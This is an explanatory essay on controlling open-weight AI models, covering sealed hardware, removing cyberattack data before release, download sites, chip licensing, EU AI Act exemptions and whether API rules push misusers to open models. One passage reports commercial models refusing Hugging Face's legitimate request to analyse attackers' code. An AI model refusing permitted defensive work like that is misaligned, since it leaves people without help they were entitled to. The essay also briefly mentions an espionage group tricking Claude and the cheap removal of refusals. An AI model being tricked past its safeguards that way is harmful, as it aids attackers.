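Customers with skilled staff could also remove the check or copy the weights into other software. Sealed hardware makes this harder. The weights arrive encrypted, and a protected part of the processor unlocks them only if the approved software is running. The customer can't read the weights or remove a built-in filter without breaking the protection. According to Ansari, Nvidia offers the underlying technology on its H100 and B200 chips, but the four large providers he examined did not offer it through their APIs. He expected them to take two or three years to do so.

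A customer who owns the machine has unlimited time to try to break into its sealed hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access, which on-premise customers have and cloud customers don't. Sealed hardware therefore offers reasonable protection against a curious employee at a bank, but much less against a state.

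With a seal, the developer also can't see what the customer asks the model. At a disconnected government site, only the government's own staff can review the logs. This is acceptable if the developer mainly wants to prevent theft of the weights. If it wants to prevent a use the government itself has ordered, it can rely on little except the contract and perhaps the threat to withhold the next model. That threat may be quite effective while models improve every few months.

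### The control points that remain

Developers have the most control before they publish the weights. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training before the open release. In Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained with the material solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. Removing the material prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, probably because a model that is good at programming can work out much of the rest.

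Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model on October 23 for the company's app and API, and Moonshot published the weights twelve days later. During that time, it could still have withheld the weights if customers had found a dangerous ability. A longer wait would give testers more time but would delay everyone who needs the download.

Download sites are the next control point. Hugging Face could delete a model's page, which would stop casual users and make new copies harder to find. But other companies republish popular models. In August 2026, NVIDIA put a converted version of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on Hugging Face (NVIDIA, 2026), so removing Moonshot's page would have left NVIDIA's up. A regulator would need to contact every download site, including those in China, and people could still share the file directly.

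Cloud companies have more lasting influence over the largest models, because few people own the eight-chip servers needed to run them. A cloud company that runs its own Kimi API can filter requests to it. If the company only rents out chips, it can close a customer's account, but the customer can take the weights elsewhere. Some networks split a model across many volunteers' computers, so no single company handles the whole request.

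Controls on chip supply reach machines that no cloud company sees, but they are imprecise. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a proposal to build a usage allowance into each chip, which would run down until the owner obtained a new licence. By his account, the circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. But no working prototype existed, and one estimate he cites was that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would then take four more years to spread.

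Such a chip would count calculations without identifying their purpose. Regulators could use it to limit how many copies of a model an organisation runs, but a determined attacker may need only one. Regulators would also need China's cooperation, because TechNode reported that Huawei announced support for Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own chips when Moonshot released the weights. Gaming cards that people already own would be unaffected.

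Licences and liability work on people who can be found and sued. R1's licence imposes almost no conditions, while Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists a licence specific to that model. A bank will obey such a licence because it has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but an anonymous criminal will ignore it. A hospital that runs R1 to advise patients is responsible for that service under health and data protection law. Making the organisation that runs a model liable is a good way to deal with careless businesses, and nobody has to monitor the model from outside.

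### The AI Act's open-source exemptions

The EU's AI Act places fewer duties on the developers of some open models. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and basic information about the model, under a licence that lets people use, change and share it. The Act doesn't require the developer to publish the training data. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines "open source" more strictly, reserving the term for models that come with their training data and code.

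A developer that qualifies doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. If the developer is based outside the EU, it doesn't need a representative there. It still needs a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of its training data.

These exemptions do not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of R1 took about 4 × 10^24, or 40% of the threshold. Since R1's licence is also permissive, DeepSeek could probably claim the exemptions.

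Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably large enough that Moonshot would have to assess and reduce its systemic risks like any closed developer, whatever the model's licence allows. That duty applies to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of training data, so a model with 104 billion active parameters passes the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used almost 15 trillion for a much smaller model in 2024, so Moonshot has very likely used more.

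The Act is less useful against people who modify a model. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, someone who retrains a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the retraining takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and removing R1's refusals takes far less. A company that did this for its own chatbot could still have duties under the Act's rules on AI products, but the Commission's powers over models would not usually apply to it.

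If the Commission asked Moonshot to withdraw K3.1 Pro, Moonshot could close its API to Europeans and delete its download page. But a German firm with a copy on its own server could keep using the model as before.

### Whether API rules drive users to open models

Goemans and colleagues warn that malicious users may turn to open-weight models instead of trying to get past a hosted model's safeguards. If these users download a model, rules enforced through an API will not stop them, and the provider can no longer monitor them.

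In the clearest recent example, Hugging Face was investigating an attack on its own systems in July 2026 and asked commercial models to analyse the attackers' code. The models refused, so Hugging Face ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 itself, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. The refusals did not stop the attackers, and the open model let Hugging Face continue its investigation. But this was a single case, and OpenAI and Anthropic offer security teams vetted access that is meant to prevent this kind of refusal.

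Other evidence suggests that many users would rather get around the rules to use a better model than switch to an open one. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign tricked Claude into helping, although Epoch AI estimates that open models then trailed the best models by only about three months on average. Chinese developers pay unauthorised resellers for Claude and GPT even though they can download Kimi for free.

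Whether strict rules on a hosted model push misusers to open models probably depends on the task. A scammer who needs fluent emails loses nothing by switching to a model from last year, but someone looking for flaws in well-defended software gives up several months of model progress, which matters in that field. Strict rules will therefore push out the least demanding misusers first, and will do the most good where the best open model is still clearly worse. According to the newsletter Interconnects, such a gap is likely to persist, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible while open models catch up on the old ones.

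It is hard to measure how many users the rules drive away, because open models also attract people for other reasons, such as price. A million tokens of output cost $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and $50 from Claude Fable 5, according to AIAIAI.FYI. A company that changes models to save 91% of its bill would probably have done so without any new rule. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes the lag between models from the time people take to switch, and finds that the existing evidence does not settle how long switching takes.

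Privacy and independence are also reasons to run a model locally. A hospital that runs its own model doesn't have to let a provider keep patients' details for 30 days, and no foreign government can switch the model off overnight, as the US government in effect did with Fable 5. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) adds that users can adapt open models to their needs and collaborate on them more easily.

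Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, gives examples of models that serve people whom commercial services had neglected. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava plants using a model that runs on their phones without a signal. There is less evidence of wider economic benefit. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, although people download them in large numbers.

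Mozilla's examples are a strong argument against restricting all open models, but a weaker one for publishing the most capable models. A model that recognises cassava disease fits on a phone and can't attack a power grid. A rule that applied only to models with advanced hacking skills would not affect farmers who use the cassava model, but it would take away the kind of model that Hugging Face used to investigate the attack on it.

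Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A ban could have stopped American companies from publishing or hosting such models, but most of the strongest ones come from China, and Americans who had already downloaded them would have kept their copies.
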